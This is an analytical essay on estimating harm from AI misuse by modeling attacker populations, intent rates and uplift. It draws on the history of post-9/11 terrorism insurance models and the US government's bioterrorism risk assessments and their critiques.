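# Modeling Attacker Populations to Estimate the Harm from AI Misuse

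## From what an AI model can do to the harm people do with it

Attacker population modeling is the practice of estimating who might attempt a given kind of attack, how many such people there are, how often they would succeed and how much harm would follow. Insurers and governments built models of this kind for terrorism in the 2000s. Researchers began building them for AI in the 2020s because the tests that developers run before releasing a model measure only what the model could help someone do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a typical result, in which novices with access to several leading AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with ordinary internet search. No test of the model can measure how many novices want to misuse that help.

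Take two countries with the same chatbot. Suppose it doubles an amateur's chance of pulling off an invoice fraud, from 5% to 10%, and that each fraud costs the victim $10,000. In the first country 2,000 people try this once a year, so successes rise from 100 to 200 and the chatbot adds $1 million in losses. In the second country, where people are better off or more afraid of the police, only 40 try. Successes rise from two to four, and the added loss is $20,000. The chatbot would get the same test score in both places. (The gap could just as well open further along: if banks in the second country held suspicious payments for a day, each success would cost less.)

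Phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people into handing over passwords or money, is an example of a large gain in capability with no visible jump in attacks. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, anyone could produce fluent phishing emails at almost no cost. Yet the FBI's complaint center recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023 over 2022, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) point out in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. An industry group's count rose gradually until March 2023 and then fell suddenly, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda guess that writing the emails was never what limited phishing, though they allow that criminals may simply have been slow to adopt the tool. The figures cover only reported attacks and much weaker models than today's, so they can't be used to estimate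 current levels of AI-assisted fraud.

### Attackers, uplift and harm

An attacker population is everyone who might attempt a given kind of attack. Modelers describe its members by skill (what they know and can do), resources (their money, equipment, helpers and time) and intent (wanting to do the harm enough to act). Existing definitions tend to cover only part of this. *Explore Terms*, a glossary from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an adversary only by harmful conduct or the intent to engage in it. Zhang proposes six attributes for describing attackers, none of which is motive. Two are kinds of skill (technical sophistication and prior domain knowledge), and four are resources (organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon).

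An attacker class is a group within the population whose members a modeler treats as alike. For example, Zhang uses a class from the research organization RAND that consists of lone individuals proficient in information security, each with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. The intent rate of a class is the share of its members who start a serious attempt in a year. The modeler decides what counts as serious. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, sets the threshold at a month of effort.

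Uplift is how much using AI increases an attacker's chance of success, or the number or scale of attacks. Measuring it requires a baseline, an estimate of what the same people would manage without AI.

Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability, usually over a year. A 1% yearly chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected harm as a certain loss of $10 million a year. This makes very different dangers comparable, but it hides the difference between an unlikely large loss and a certain smaller one, which most governments would care about.

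A risk tier is a level in a developer's safety framework that triggers specific safeguards when a model reaches it. A tier defined by what a model can do or help someone do is a capability threshold. A model that crosses a low threshold might be released only to verified users, and one that crosses a high threshold might not be released to the public. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that a developer who never measures the risk itself cannot know how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. The tiers also depend on assumptions about the attacker, which company frameworks often leave vague.

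### The population equation

Putting these pieces together gives an equation for expected yearly harm:

$$H = \sum_c M_c \times i_c \times a_c \times p_c \times h_c$$

For each attacker class *c*, *M* is the number of people with the means to try, *i* is the intent rate, *a* is the number of attempts per person per year among those who try, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds given the AI model available, and *h* is the harm per success, in dollars or deaths. The harm that AI adds is *H* with the model minus *H* without it. The model can change any of the five terms.

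*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same breakdown: the number of actors, attempts per actor per year, the chance of success and the damage. It estimates actors and attempts separately because AI may affect them for different reasons. Better prospects draw in more people, and faster tools let each person attack more often. The distinction also matters for defense, since one arrest stops a single busy attacker but does little about a hundred new ones.

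In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a shorter form. They multiply the yearly volume of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, add up the results across routes of attack, and subtract the same sum without AI. They argue that thresholds for misuse should rest on expected harm, because companies' present thresholds differ so much in wording and scope that outsiders can hardly compare them. Their volume term combines people, intent and attempts. This is convenient for cybercrime, where there are incidents to count. For an attack that nobody has yet carried out, the modeler has to derive the volume from people and their intentions, the hardest terms to estimate.

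### Why the classes have to be added up

If we skip the classes and multiply the number of people by an average intent rate and an average chance of success, the estimate will be wrong whenever skill and intent are related.

Suppose 100,000 people have the means to attempt some attack, and 1,000 of them have relevant training. Each year, one in 100 of the trained people makes an attempt, and half of those attempts succeed. Among the other 99,000, one in 1,000 makes an attempt, with a 1% chance of success. The trained group makes ten attempts and succeeds five times, while the untrained group makes 99 attempts and succeeds about once, for a total of about six successes. Averaged over all 100,000 people, the intent rate is 0.109% and the chance of success is 1.49%. Multiplying these averages by the population gives only 1.6 successes, about a quarter of the correct total. If the trained people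 were instead more reluctant than the others because they had careers to lose, and only one in 10,000 of them tried, the averages would overestimate the total, giving 1.5 successes instead of 1.0.

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Multiplying the averages leaves out the covariance. Averaging the chance of success only over people who try would correct the calculation, but finding that average requires knowing who tries, which again means dividing people into classes.

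Righetti reports two reasons, from interviews with experts on biological weapons, to expect the covariance to be positive, at least for the hardest attacks. Specialists are more aware that such an attack is an option. They may also be more likely to try because they are more likely to succeed. Someone facing a year of work for a 1% chance of success has less reason to start than someone facing three months for a 20% chance. He therefore gives people with doctorates in laboratory biology ten times the intent rate of people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering. That factor is a judgment, and he puts a 90% chance on the specialists' true rate being between a tenth of his central estimate and ten times it.

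The problem is older than AI. US agencies long set counterterrorism priorities with the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, in which threat roughly corresponds to the number of attempts, vulnerability to their chance of success and consequence to the harm. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that the formula can lead agencies to allocate defensive resources poorly, and Cox (2009) lists its failure to adjust for correlations among its components as a fundamental limitation. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) endorsed a looser version, in which risk is some function of the three. The two positions are compatible because a function can include the correlations that a plain product leaves out. Adding up the risk from each class of attacker is a simple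 way to include them.

People within a class still differ from one another. The equation also treats each class's intent and choice of target as fixed, but real attackers adapt to defenses.

### A thousand attackers on a bell curve

How much difference uplift makes depends heavily on how hard the task is. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people are willing to attempt an attack and their skill follows a bell curve, with about two-thirds of them within one standard deviation of the average. Everyone with the skill the task needs succeeds, and everyone else fails. An AI model then raises everyone's effective skill by half a standard deviation.

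| Skill the task needs | Able without AI | Able with AI | Relative growth | People added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations above average | 1.4 | 6.2 | 4.6 times | about 5 |
| 1 standard deviation above average | 159 | 309 | 1.9 times | 150 |

The hard task shows the larger relative growth, and the easier task shows by far the larger absolute growth. Both descriptions are correct, so a writer can choose the one that alarms or the one that reassures. Expected harm depends on the absolute number multiplied by the harm per success. If each person makes one attempt, the five people added at the hard task outweigh the 150 added at the easier one only if a success at the hard task does about 31 times as much harm. An epidemic would do far more than that compared with an ordinary fraud.

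For a catastrophic attack, it may matter more whether even one person can carry it out. If the 1,000 people are a random draw from the curve, the chance that at least one of them can do the hard task rises from 74% to 99.8%.

The people AI adds at the hard task were already very good and fell just short, with skill between 2.5 and 3 standard deviations above average. An average person gains as much skill from AI but still fails by a wide margin. A trial that tests uplift on ordinary recruits could therefore look reassuring even though AI had more than quadrupled the number of able attackers. With 50 random members of this population in a group with the model and 50 in a group without it, the chance that nobody in either group completes the task is about two in three.

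The factor of 4.6 depends on the shape of the skill curve, in which the number of people falls by a larger proportion with each step up in skill. If it fell by the same proportion each time, the same uplift would multiply the number of able people by the same factor however hard the task. Telling the two shapes apart would take data on a handful of people per thousand, which is hard to collect because willing attackers don't volunteer for skill tests. The factor also assumes that AI boosts everyone's skill equally. A model that answers beginners' questions well might do nothing for people near the top, in which case the first row of the table would not change. Murray, Quarks and colleagues modeled nine kinds of cyberattack and found no consistent pattern of AI helping low-skill attackers more than high-skill ones, or the reverse.

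### Where AI enters the sum

AI can make more people able to carry out an attack, as in the bell-curve example, and it can make more people willing to try. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that AI could greatly expand the pool of people capable of severe harm, and that by helping attackers evade surveillance it could weaken the fear of punishment that now deters most people. Willingness could conceivably fall instead if would-be attackers believe that the developer is watching their conversations. An attacker who works faster also makes more attempts a year, and these add to the sum just as extra attackers do.

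Finally, AI can raise the harm per attack, such as by letting attackers target larger and better-defended victims. In the cyberattack models of Murray, Quarks and colleagues, the number of attackers, their attempts, their success and the damage all contribute to the increase in harm, in proportions that vary by type of attack. A test that measures only the chance of success would therefore miss part of the increase.

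Few people have tried to estimate every term in the equation for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes the field's methods as resting on a small number of publications, and most of these are too recent for anyone to have checked their estimates against events. Older fields have longer records. Insurers and the US government both had to quantify terrorists' intentions from very few attacks. Planners of security patrols had to account for attackers who watch the defense and respond to it. Several forecasts of mass-casualty terrorism have passed their target dates, so their accuracy can now be checked.

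Among the attempts that concern AI, Righetti's epidemic model and the cybercrime models estimate every term in the sum. AI companies' misuse reports give a partial picture of the people who actually try to misuse AI, and the companies' risk tiers depend on often unstated assumptions about such people. Anterola and colleagues come closest to a decision rule, using classes of attacker to determine when a model becomes too dangerous to release without further safeguards.

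## Insurers' terrorism models after September 11, 2001

Before September 11, 2001, US insurers generally covered terrorism under ordinary commercial policies. The attacks cost the insurance industry about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) bore about two-thirds of that. Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism from their policies, and banks were unwilling to finance large buildings without the coverage. In November 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which required insurers to offer terrorism coverage to commercial customers and promised federal money if losses grew very large. Insurers had until late February 2003 to set their prices, with almost no past claims to base them on.

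### Catastrophe models and exceedance curves

Insurers already used catastrophe models for hurricanes and earthquakes. To build one, a modeler lists possible disasters, assigns each a yearly rate and calculates what each would cost under the insurer's policies. A computer then simulates thousands of years, with disasters occurring at their assigned rates, and adds up the losses in each year.

Ranking those years by loss gives the exceedance curve, which shows the yearly chance of losing at least any given amount. In a run of 10,000 simulated years, 100 years are at least as bad as the 100th-worst, so the insurer has a 1% chance each year of a loss that large or larger. Insurers call this the 100-year loss, though nothing stops it from happening two years in a row. The area under the curve is the expected yearly loss:

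$$E[L] = \int_0^\infty P(L \ge x)\,dx$$

This is the *H* of the population equation, counted in insured dollars.

The Treasury report includes a loss curve for a ransomware attack on a large email provider, calculated for the cyber policies of 23 small insurers. The 20-year loss is $51.6 million, the 1,000-year loss is more than $1.7 billion, and the average loss is $20.5 million a year. A single company that held all those policies and set aside $20.5 million a year for such losses would break even in the very long run, if it survived the years with large losses.

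The rates of natural disasters come from geology, weather science and long records, but for terrorism somebody had to estimate what people would decide to do.

### From threat groups to losses in the RMS model

Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a modeling company founded at Stanford University, launched the first commercial model of US terrorism risk in 2002. The mathematician Gordon Woo designed it.

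The model started from the groups that might attack, at first mainly al-Qaeda. It represented what a group wanted as a "utility" for each kind of attack on each kind of target, and weighed this against what the group was able to do. Intent here includes how much harm a group wants to cause, as well as whether it wants to cause any. Woo (2005), in *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA*, contrasts al-Qaeda with the Irish Republican Army. The IRA had shown that it could mount massive attacks on British cities, but it telephoned warnings because its supporters would not have accepted mass killing. A model based only on capabilities would have treated the two groups as similar.

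At its launch, the model covered 16 types of attack, from conventional explosives to nuclear weapons, on about 1,500 US targets, according to Insurance Journal. By about 2013, according to RMS's *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk*, it simulated more than 90,000 attacks, covering 35 attack types and 9,800 targets worldwide.

RMS based its ranking of targets partly on past attacks. Peter Ulrich, an RMS executive, told Congress in *Terrorism Threats and the Insurance Market* (2006) that the company had a catalog of over 24,000 terrorist events. About 45% of large jihadist attacks had taken place in a country's political or economic capital, and two-thirds in one of its five main cities. RMS applied this pattern to the United States. For attacks that had never happened, Ulrich said, the company had to use "supposition", informed by experts and by material such as a survey of statements about unconventional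 weapons on jihadist websites.

LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a RAND paper, describe how the model put these judgments together. It began with the overall probability of an attack and divided it among cities, types of target and types of attack. Roughly, the yearly rate of one scenario *s* is

$$\lambda_s = \lambda \times P(\text{city}) \times P(\text{target} \mid \text{city}) \times P(\text{attack type} \mid \text{target})$$

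Suppose a successful attack happens once every ten years, and 40% of these attacks are in New York. Of the New York attacks, 5% hit a certain office tower, and one in ten of those uses a truck bomb. A truck bomb at this tower is then a 1-in-5,000-year event. If it would cost $5 billion, it adds $1 million to the expected yearly loss. An error in the overall attack rate carries through to every scenario in the catalog.

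In the last step, RMS calculated damage from the physics of blasts and the spread of contaminants. Woo calls this "essentially" an objective technical problem, and engineers can check the estimates against tests and past explosions. The model's output can look more certain than it is, because it multiplies a careful damage estimate by a guessed attack rate.

### Where the attack rate came from

RMS split the overall rate into two parts, the number of attacks that terrorists attempt each year and the share that the authorities foil:

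$$\lambda = A \times (1 - q)$$

*A* corresponds to the product of three terms in the population equation: the number of people, the intent rate and the attempts per person. Escaping the police is one part of the equation's chance of success. RMS used no classified information and had no count of the people. Ulrich told Congress that it would help to know how many suspected jihadist sympathizers there were, where they were concentrated, and how many plots the intelligence services had stopped without telling anyone.

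Much of the estimate therefore came from expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probabilities from specialists when data are scarce. RMS consulted terrorism researchers at the University of St Andrews and RAND, analysts at the defense publisher Jane's, and senior US officials. LaTourrette and Willis report that RMS repeated the elicitation twice a year.

The foiled share, *q*, had more evidence behind it. RMS made it depend on the number of plotters, since each extra person gives a friend, relative or informer another chance to expose the plan. If each plotter independently had a 20% chance of exposing the plot, a lone attacker would escape detection 80% of the time, a pair 64% and a group of ten only 11%. The 20% is invented, and plotters are not always independent. Brothers, like those who bombed the 2013 Boston Marathon, share a family, so they are less likely to be exposed than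 two strangers. In this model, uplift that lets one person do the work of several would also make the plot harder to detect, because fewer people would be involved.

RMS used court convictions as its data. About 30 major US plots led to terrorism convictions in the decade after September 2001. Before the Boston bombing, only three major plotters had reached the point of attack, and all three failed: a shoe bomber, an underwear bomber and the man who tried to blow up a car in Times Square. If those three are among the 30, the authorities foiled about 90% of the plots. If each of the three bombs had had an even chance of working, we would expect one or two to have succeeded.

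Convictions are an unusually concrete source on attackers, but a skewed one. They leave out plots that the plotters gave up and plots that the police disrupted quietly. A conviction also proves willingness more than ability, and RMS itself described many of the perpetrators as amateurs "with more enthusiasm than skill". Counting their plots as near-attacks makes both *A* and *q* too high. The two errors can cancel out in the estimate of today's rate, but they wouldn't if something made the amateurs competent.

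### The path of least resistance

Woo modeled where attacks would occur using Sun Tzu's principle that an army, like water, avoids strength and moves toward weakness. Terrorists in his model weigh the damage an attack would do against its difficulty and the target's defenses. They are rational in the game-theoretic sense, which requires only that they act on consistent preferences, so someone who values martyrdom can be rational.

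When one target becomes harder to attack, the attacker switches to another, an effect called displacement. Woo's best example is Istanbul in November 2003. The United States had spent several hundred million dollars strengthening its embassies, and terrorists who had scouted the US mission there found its security too tight. Bombers instead struck the British consulate and the local headquarters of the bank HSBC. LaTourrette and Willis conclude that counting the attacks a security measure prevents at one site can overstate its benefit, since the risk may have moved elsewhere.

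The principle can be made to fit almost any attack after the fact. RMS later presented the London transport bombings of July 2005 as a validation, because the bombers chose trains and a bus over a guarded government building. If they had hit a government building, someone could still have defended the principle by saying the building was less well guarded than it looked. Testing the principle would require a ranking of targets published before the attack.

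Woo also argued that each major attack makes another less likely, because the government tightens security afterward. On this view, major attacks do not occur at random like earthquakes, and three or more separate ones in a year are extremely improbable. This is plausible, but the historical record provides little evidence for or against it, because even if attacks came purely at random at an average of one a decade, a year with two or more would occur only about once in 200 years.

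### AIR's former officials and the fight over prices

RMS's main rival, AIR Worldwide, relied more on people who had worked in counterterrorism. Churney (2006), in *Perspectives on Terrorism Modelling*, names a panel of five, including a former senior FBI official, a retired CIA and Pentagon terrorism specialist and a retired deputy assistant secretary of energy. The panel assessed each group's aims, resources, local presence, past attacks and likely reaction to security. AIR combined their answers with the Delphi method, in which experts typically give separate estimates, see the others' answers and then revise their own. AIR used the resulting threat index, which covered targets, weapons and places, to simulate 500,000 years of attacks.

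AIR's panel could account for a group's peculiarities that no general rule would capture, while RMS's rule could be applied to a newly fortified building without reconvening a panel. AIR advertised its panel's 150 years of combined experience, but that doesn't show whether the members' probabilities were accurate, and large attacks were too rare for anyone to have checked. The two companies also consulted people from overlapping circles, so agreement between their models would have been weak evidence that either was right.

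AIR's model soon became the subject of a public dispute. Its parent company, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), supplied benchmark prices to about 1,500 insurers and used the model to propose terrorism rates. The proposal put New York, Washington, Chicago and San Francisco in a top tier of risk. *Regulator Slams ISO Over Terror Projections* (Brostoff, 2003) reported that Lawrence Mirel, the insurance regulator for Washington, called the figures "highly speculative". An ISO spokesman conceded that there was little historical data. New York's regulator, Gregory Serio, said, "We don't allow modeling in New York."

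Richard Thomas, chief US underwriter at the insurer AIG, had a different complaint. He said in Hays (2003), *ISO Terror Risk Analysis Scored*, that AIR's analysis was static, whereas terrorists who see that a target is hard to hit "will move on". He also objected that the proposal treated every building in New York City as equally exposed. A state legislator raised the same objection about the Bronx, which had no trophy buildings.

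*ISO Agrees On Rates For N.Y.C And D.C* (Hays, 2003) reports that ISO negotiated a rate of $300 a year per $1 million of coverage, before the insurer's own expenses, for most commercial property in Manhattan below 59th Street. The rate was $180 for the rest of the city and $10 for the rest of New York State. The Manhattan rate is what an insurer would need if every building there faced total destruction once in about 3,300 years, while the $10 rate corresponds to once in 100,000 years.

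Some of the criticism was about price. Mirel asked who would stay in Washington at those prices, which was a reasonable concern for a regulator but not evidence that the risk was lower. The objection about the Bronx was valid, and the settlement fixed the flaw. But nobody had data that could show whether $300 was closer to the truth than $100 or $900, and the final numbers came from bargaining as well as modeling.

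### How the estimates moved

RMS revised its model every year. Claims Journal (2004) reported that after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, RMS added more railway and subway stations to its targets and let clients choose among more and less pessimistic outlooks. In 2005 RMS announced that the risk of extreme attacks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, had risen for the next five years, but that the risk of an attack on US soil had fallen slightly because of better security. Insurance Journal reported both changes but gave no figures.

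LaTourrette and Willis provide a figure for 2007. They used the RMS model to ask how much a proposed rule on identity documents at US land borders would have to reduce terrorism in order to pay for itself. With RMS's standard estimate, the expected loss from terrorism was $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, and the rule would have to cut the risk by 7% to 13%. The range reflects different ways of putting a price on deaths and injuries, with no allowance for error in the attack rate. When they halved the risk, the required cut rose to between 14% and 26%; when they doubled it, the cut fell to between 3.5% and 6.6%. They also warned that the model, built for commercial insurers, left out government property, wider economic damage and casualties among people who weren't at work. (RMS sponsored the RAND center where they did the study, which the paper discloses.)

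In 2014 RMS lowered its estimates of how often large attacks would occur in Canada, Denmark, Ireland, Italy and the United Kingdom. It credited better-funded intelligence agencies, and noted that the risk from lone attackers remained high. According to *The Trouble with Terrorism Risk Models* (Pearce, 2014), the company put the worldwide frequency of large attacks 85% below its 2006 level. A few days after the announcement, Britain raised its official threat level to "severe" because of the wars in Iraq and Syria. Pearce argued that the next day's headlines could make such a model obsolete. Chris Folkman of RMS replied that the company could only assess the risk as it stood and would recalibrate as often as necessary.

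Pearce was right that no one could have predicted the Islamic State from a decade of data on al-Qaeda plots. Still, a higher official threat level doesn't contradict RMS's cut, because the threat level covers attacks of any size. Several of the deadliest attacks in Western Europe over the next two years were in Paris, Brussels and Nice, outside the five countries. Chia (2016) notes that recent attacks of this kind killed many people but did little damage to property. That year her company, AIR, raised its estimate of the frequency of US attacks, but its model excluded shootings. That is sensible for insuring buildings, but anyone using the model to estimate deaths would miss a large share of them.

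### What two quiet decades can test

At the 2007 rate, modeled losses would total $27 billion to $52 billion over ten years. Actual insured losses from terrorism in the United States have been very small by comparison. By 2013, critics of the federal program could point out that no incident had required its use in more than ten years. The Treasury estimates that insurers collected about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 through 2025. Captive insurers, which companies set up to cover their own risks, collected another $13.1 billion.

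The models would usually produce a long run of quiet years, because most of the expected loss comes from rare, enormous attacks. Such a run therefore doesn't show that their estimates were far too high. RMS reported that the standard deviation of its modeled yearly loss was almost six times the average. The simplest model with a ratio of six has one possible attack, which always causes the same loss and has a 1-in-37 chance of happening each year. That model would show no losses over 19 years about 59% of the time.

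The attack rate is easier to test than the loss. RMS wrote in July 2020 that nobody had carried out a successful terrorist vehicle bombing in the United States since September 2001. If such attacks came at random and the true rate were one every five years, the chance of a gap that long would be about 2%, so we can be fairly confident that the rate was lower. The chance would be 68% at one attack every 50 years and 96% at one every 500 years. The record is hardly enough to distinguish between those two rates, though the higher one would justify ten times the premium.

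RMS reported that when it replayed the foiled and failed plots of the decade after 2001, allowing for those that might have succeeded, the resulting frequency of attacks closely matched its model. This is better evidence than a count of successful attacks, but it isn't independent, because RMS also used terrorism convictions to set the model's frequency.

The models' estimates for the worst attacks remain untested. AIR put insured losses from a truck bomb in New York at $12 billion and from a biological attack there at $778 billion. If the truck bomb had a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and the biological attack 1 in 5,000, the biological attack would add more to the expected loss ($156 million a year against $120 million). No one could check the probability of such a rare attack within a lifetime. Ulrich told Congress that the assessment's volatility came mainly from the severity of such attacks,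 more than from the frequency of attacks in general.

RMS responds to the claim that nobody can model human behavior by saying that it models terrorists' strategy and leaves individual movements to the police. It assumes that terrorists maximize damage, and calls this conservative because a less clever attacker would do less damage. The assumption is conservative for the national total but can understate losses in particular places. The model put more than 75% of expected losses in five urban areas (41% in New York alone), but the attacks in Boston, Orlando and El Paso all happened elsewhere. Those attacks destroyed little property, so they are weak evidence about the distribution of insured losses, but they suggest that people who attack alone choose targets for more personal reasons than the model assumes.

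### The models and the federal backstop in 2025 and 2026

Insurers now use the models largely to avoid concentrating too much coverage in one place. As early as 2006, Ulrich described companies that capped their total coverage within 400 meters of any point, or their possible loss from a single truck bomb. Setting these caps requires a map and a damage estimate, but no estimate of how often attacks occur. RMS, renamed Moody's RMS under its new owner, also markets the models for reports to the insurance market Lloyd's, rating agencies and the US Treasury.

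The Treasury asks insurers each year to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. In the 2025 exercise, set in Newark, estimated insured losses were about $1.5 billion. In the 2026 exercise, a combined physical and cyber attack on data centers in Ashburn, Virginia, they were about $14.6 billion, including $12.9 billion in cyber losses. The federal government would initially pay about $4.8 billion of the Ashburn total. Neither exercise included an estimate of the attack's probability.

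The program currently makes federal payments only when insured losses from attacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism exceed $200 million in a year. An insurer must first bear losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines. The government pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses, until total insured losses reach $100 billion, and recovers some or all of its money through surcharges on commercial policies.

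RMS has long supported this backstop and argues that most insurers would leave the market without federal help. It also argues that the frequency of attacks is "quite narrowly bounded". The two claims are compatible, since a rare attack can still bankrupt an insurer whose customers are concentrated in Manhattan. In 2006 RMS calculated that insurers already bore more than 80% of the expected loss, with the government mainly covering the most extreme losses. That calculation depends on the probabilities of the largest attacks, for which there is the least evidence.

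In 2005 Woo hoped that, as the models matured, the market might rely less on the government. Congress has renewed the federal terrorism insurance program four times. In 2026 the House voted 373 to 15, and the Senate unanimously, to extend it from the end of 2027 to the end of 2034, according to *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance*, a page by RER, a real estate lobby group that supports the extension. The two chambers still had to reconcile their bills, which differ on how large an attack must be before the Treasury can certify it. One argument for renewal, made in the Washington Examiner's *Renew the terrorism risk insurance program*, is that private insurers still have trouble modeling the risk completely.

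## The US government's bioterrorism risk assessments

The US government has to decide which vaccines, drugs and detectors to pay for, so it needs to compare the diseases an attacker might use. In 1999 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sorted possible biological weapons into three categories. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) cites that list as an early example of assessments that focused on worst cases and usually paid little or no attention to real adversaries' capabilities or intentions.

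In 2004 President George W. Bush ordered a new assessment of biological threats every two years, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued the first in 2006. This Bioterrorism Risk Assessment covered 28 bacteria, viruses and toxins from the CDC's categories of bioterrorism agents. Its results are classified, but much of the method became public through a very critical review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008), by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The reviewers and DHS disagreed over whether the chance that a terrorist picks a certain weapon is the same kind of number as the chance that a pump fails.

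### Seventeen steps

An event tree is a branching diagram of how something could go wrong. Each step has several possible outcomes, and each outcome has a probability that can depend on what happened at earlier steps. A complete path through the tree is a scenario, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the path:

$$P(s) = P(e_1) \times P(e_2 \mid e_1) \times \dots \times P(e_n \mid e_1, \dots, e_{n-1})$$

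The modeler multiplies this by the harm the scenario would do and adds up the results for all scenarios. RMS did much the same in fewer steps, using city, target and attack type.

Engineers developed the method in the 1970s for accidents at nuclear power plants, where a step might be whether a valve opens. Battelle, the contractor that built the bioterrorism tree, told the Council's reviewers in 2006 that applying the method to bioterrorism was "in general straightforward", according to slides that DHS (2008) later released. The tree had 17 steps. It began with how often each kind of group starts an attack, followed by the choice of target and agent. Later steps covered the group's preparations, and at five of the 17 steps the authorities might stop or notice the attack.

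For a single agent, the tree could have more than 35 million scenarios. The National Research Council reports that a typical scenario would kill tens of thousands of people and had a probability of around one in ten billion, given that the attacker used that agent. A million such scenarios with 20,000 deaths each would add two deaths to the expected total. Nobody can check such a small probability against real events, so the accuracy of the total depended on the separate judgments that Battelle multiplied together.

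Battelle divided attackers into four classes: international terrorist organizations, state-sponsored groups, domestic organizations, and individuals or small groups. It described each class by technical ability, money, motivation and past activity, which roughly match the skill, resources and intent of an attacker population. It used the international historical record and intelligence to estimate how often each class would begin an attack. This rate combines three terms of the population equation (people, intent rate and attempts per person), so a reader could not tell whether a class's rate was high because the class was large or because its members were determined.

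For the attackers' choices, Battelle relied on expert elicitation. It set the probabilities of different targets by comparing them in pairs. For the agents, intelligence analysts made a coarse ranking, based mainly on familiarity, and Battelle scored each agent on its properties. It then combined the two in a weighted product:

$$P(\text{agent}) \propto (\text{analysts' score})^{0.6} \times (\text{properties score})^{0.4}$$

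The weights are also a judgment, and the ranking may have depended heavily on them. According to the National Research Council, three of the 28 agents accounted for about 80% of the probability of selection. The reviewers wanted the department to print these probabilities next to each agent's risk, so that readers could see whether an agent ranked high because it was deadly or because experts expected terrorists to choose it.

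### "A Call for Change"

The reviewers made 13 recommendations. The harshest was that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected its faults.

The National Research Council's central objection was that, for decisions this complex, the probability that an adversary takes a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Unlike a reactor valve that sticks, terrorists look for weaknesses and adjust to what the government does. In the 2006 tree, if scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the modeled probability that an attacker would choose it stayed the same until someone asked the experts again.

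The National Research Council described three replacement models in which the attacker tries to do as much damage as possible. The simplest kept Battelle's tree but replaced the fixed probabilities at the attacker's steps with decisions, so the attacker always takes the branch with the highest expected damage. In the second, the government chooses its defenses, the attacker sees them and picks the worst attack still available, and the government then uses the defenses it has bought to limit the damage. The third was a game whose payoffs vary at random, so that attacks nearly as bad as the worst one still show up in the results. The reviewers also suggested using red teams, people who play the terrorists and try to win.

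None of these models would show how often attacks occur. The reviewers called the tree's first step, the frequency of attacks, a "distracting embellishment" and told the department to delete it. Deleting it is reasonable when dividing a fixed budget among defenses, but estimating expected harm per year or deciding how large the budget should be requires that step.

The reviewers also found a mistake in the arithmetic for repeated attacks. Suppose a group has carried out one attack and gets away with each further one with probability λ. The expected number of successful attacks is

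$$1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}$$

The 2006 report instead used 1 + λ/(1+λ)². If λ is 0.9, the correct answer is 10, but the report's formula gives 1.25 and Battelle's proposed correction gives 91. Even the correct formula assumes that a second attack is as easy as the first, which is implausible given how much the government changed after September 11.

Finally, they objected that the department had published only relative risks, dividing each agent's risk by the total so that the 28 shares added up to one. The National Research Council pointed out that these shares would not change even if cheap household detectors, a public that knew to stay indoors and quick quarantines together cut the harm from every agent by two-thirds.

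### The department's reply

DHS (2008) answered a draft of the review at length and accepted very little of the final verdict. It pointed out that the same committee had called the method "adequate but incomplete" in an interim report a year earlier. The committee said it had changed its view because it read the full 2006 assessment only after the interim report came out. The department replied that, according to its records, copies went to the chair and another key member in October 2006, months before that report.

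Part of the department's reply dealt with plain errors. It said that the reviewers had criticized the wrong model of disease spread, one planned for 2008. The 2006 assessment had used that type of model for only the six contagious agents. The department admitted the mistake about repeated attacks but said that the mistake had no effect, because a factor that multiplies every agent's risk cancels out when each agent's risk is divided by the total. This is right if the factor was the same for every agent. But the chance of further attacks in Battelle's tree depended on the type of group, and different groups could prefer different targets and agents, so the mistake could in principle have changed the ranking slightly.

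The department said that its customers in the White House had asked for relative risk, and that removing the normalization would take the "push of a button". A ranking helps someone decide which vaccine to develop first, but not whether to spend the next billion dollars on vaccines or on airport security.

The department's best argument was that a terrorist cannot always pick the most damaging option without knowing which option that is. Biological attacks are complicated, and the department noted that even the government, with a decade of work on modeling them, could not always predict their consequences. A realistic model would need to use the damage that terrorists *expect* to do, and nobody had data on that. The department also denied that its probabilities ignored the attacker's intelligence, since the analysts who supplied them had thought about terrorists' goals and past decisions.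 Stephen Pollock, a member of the committee, had defended this view at a meeting in 2007.

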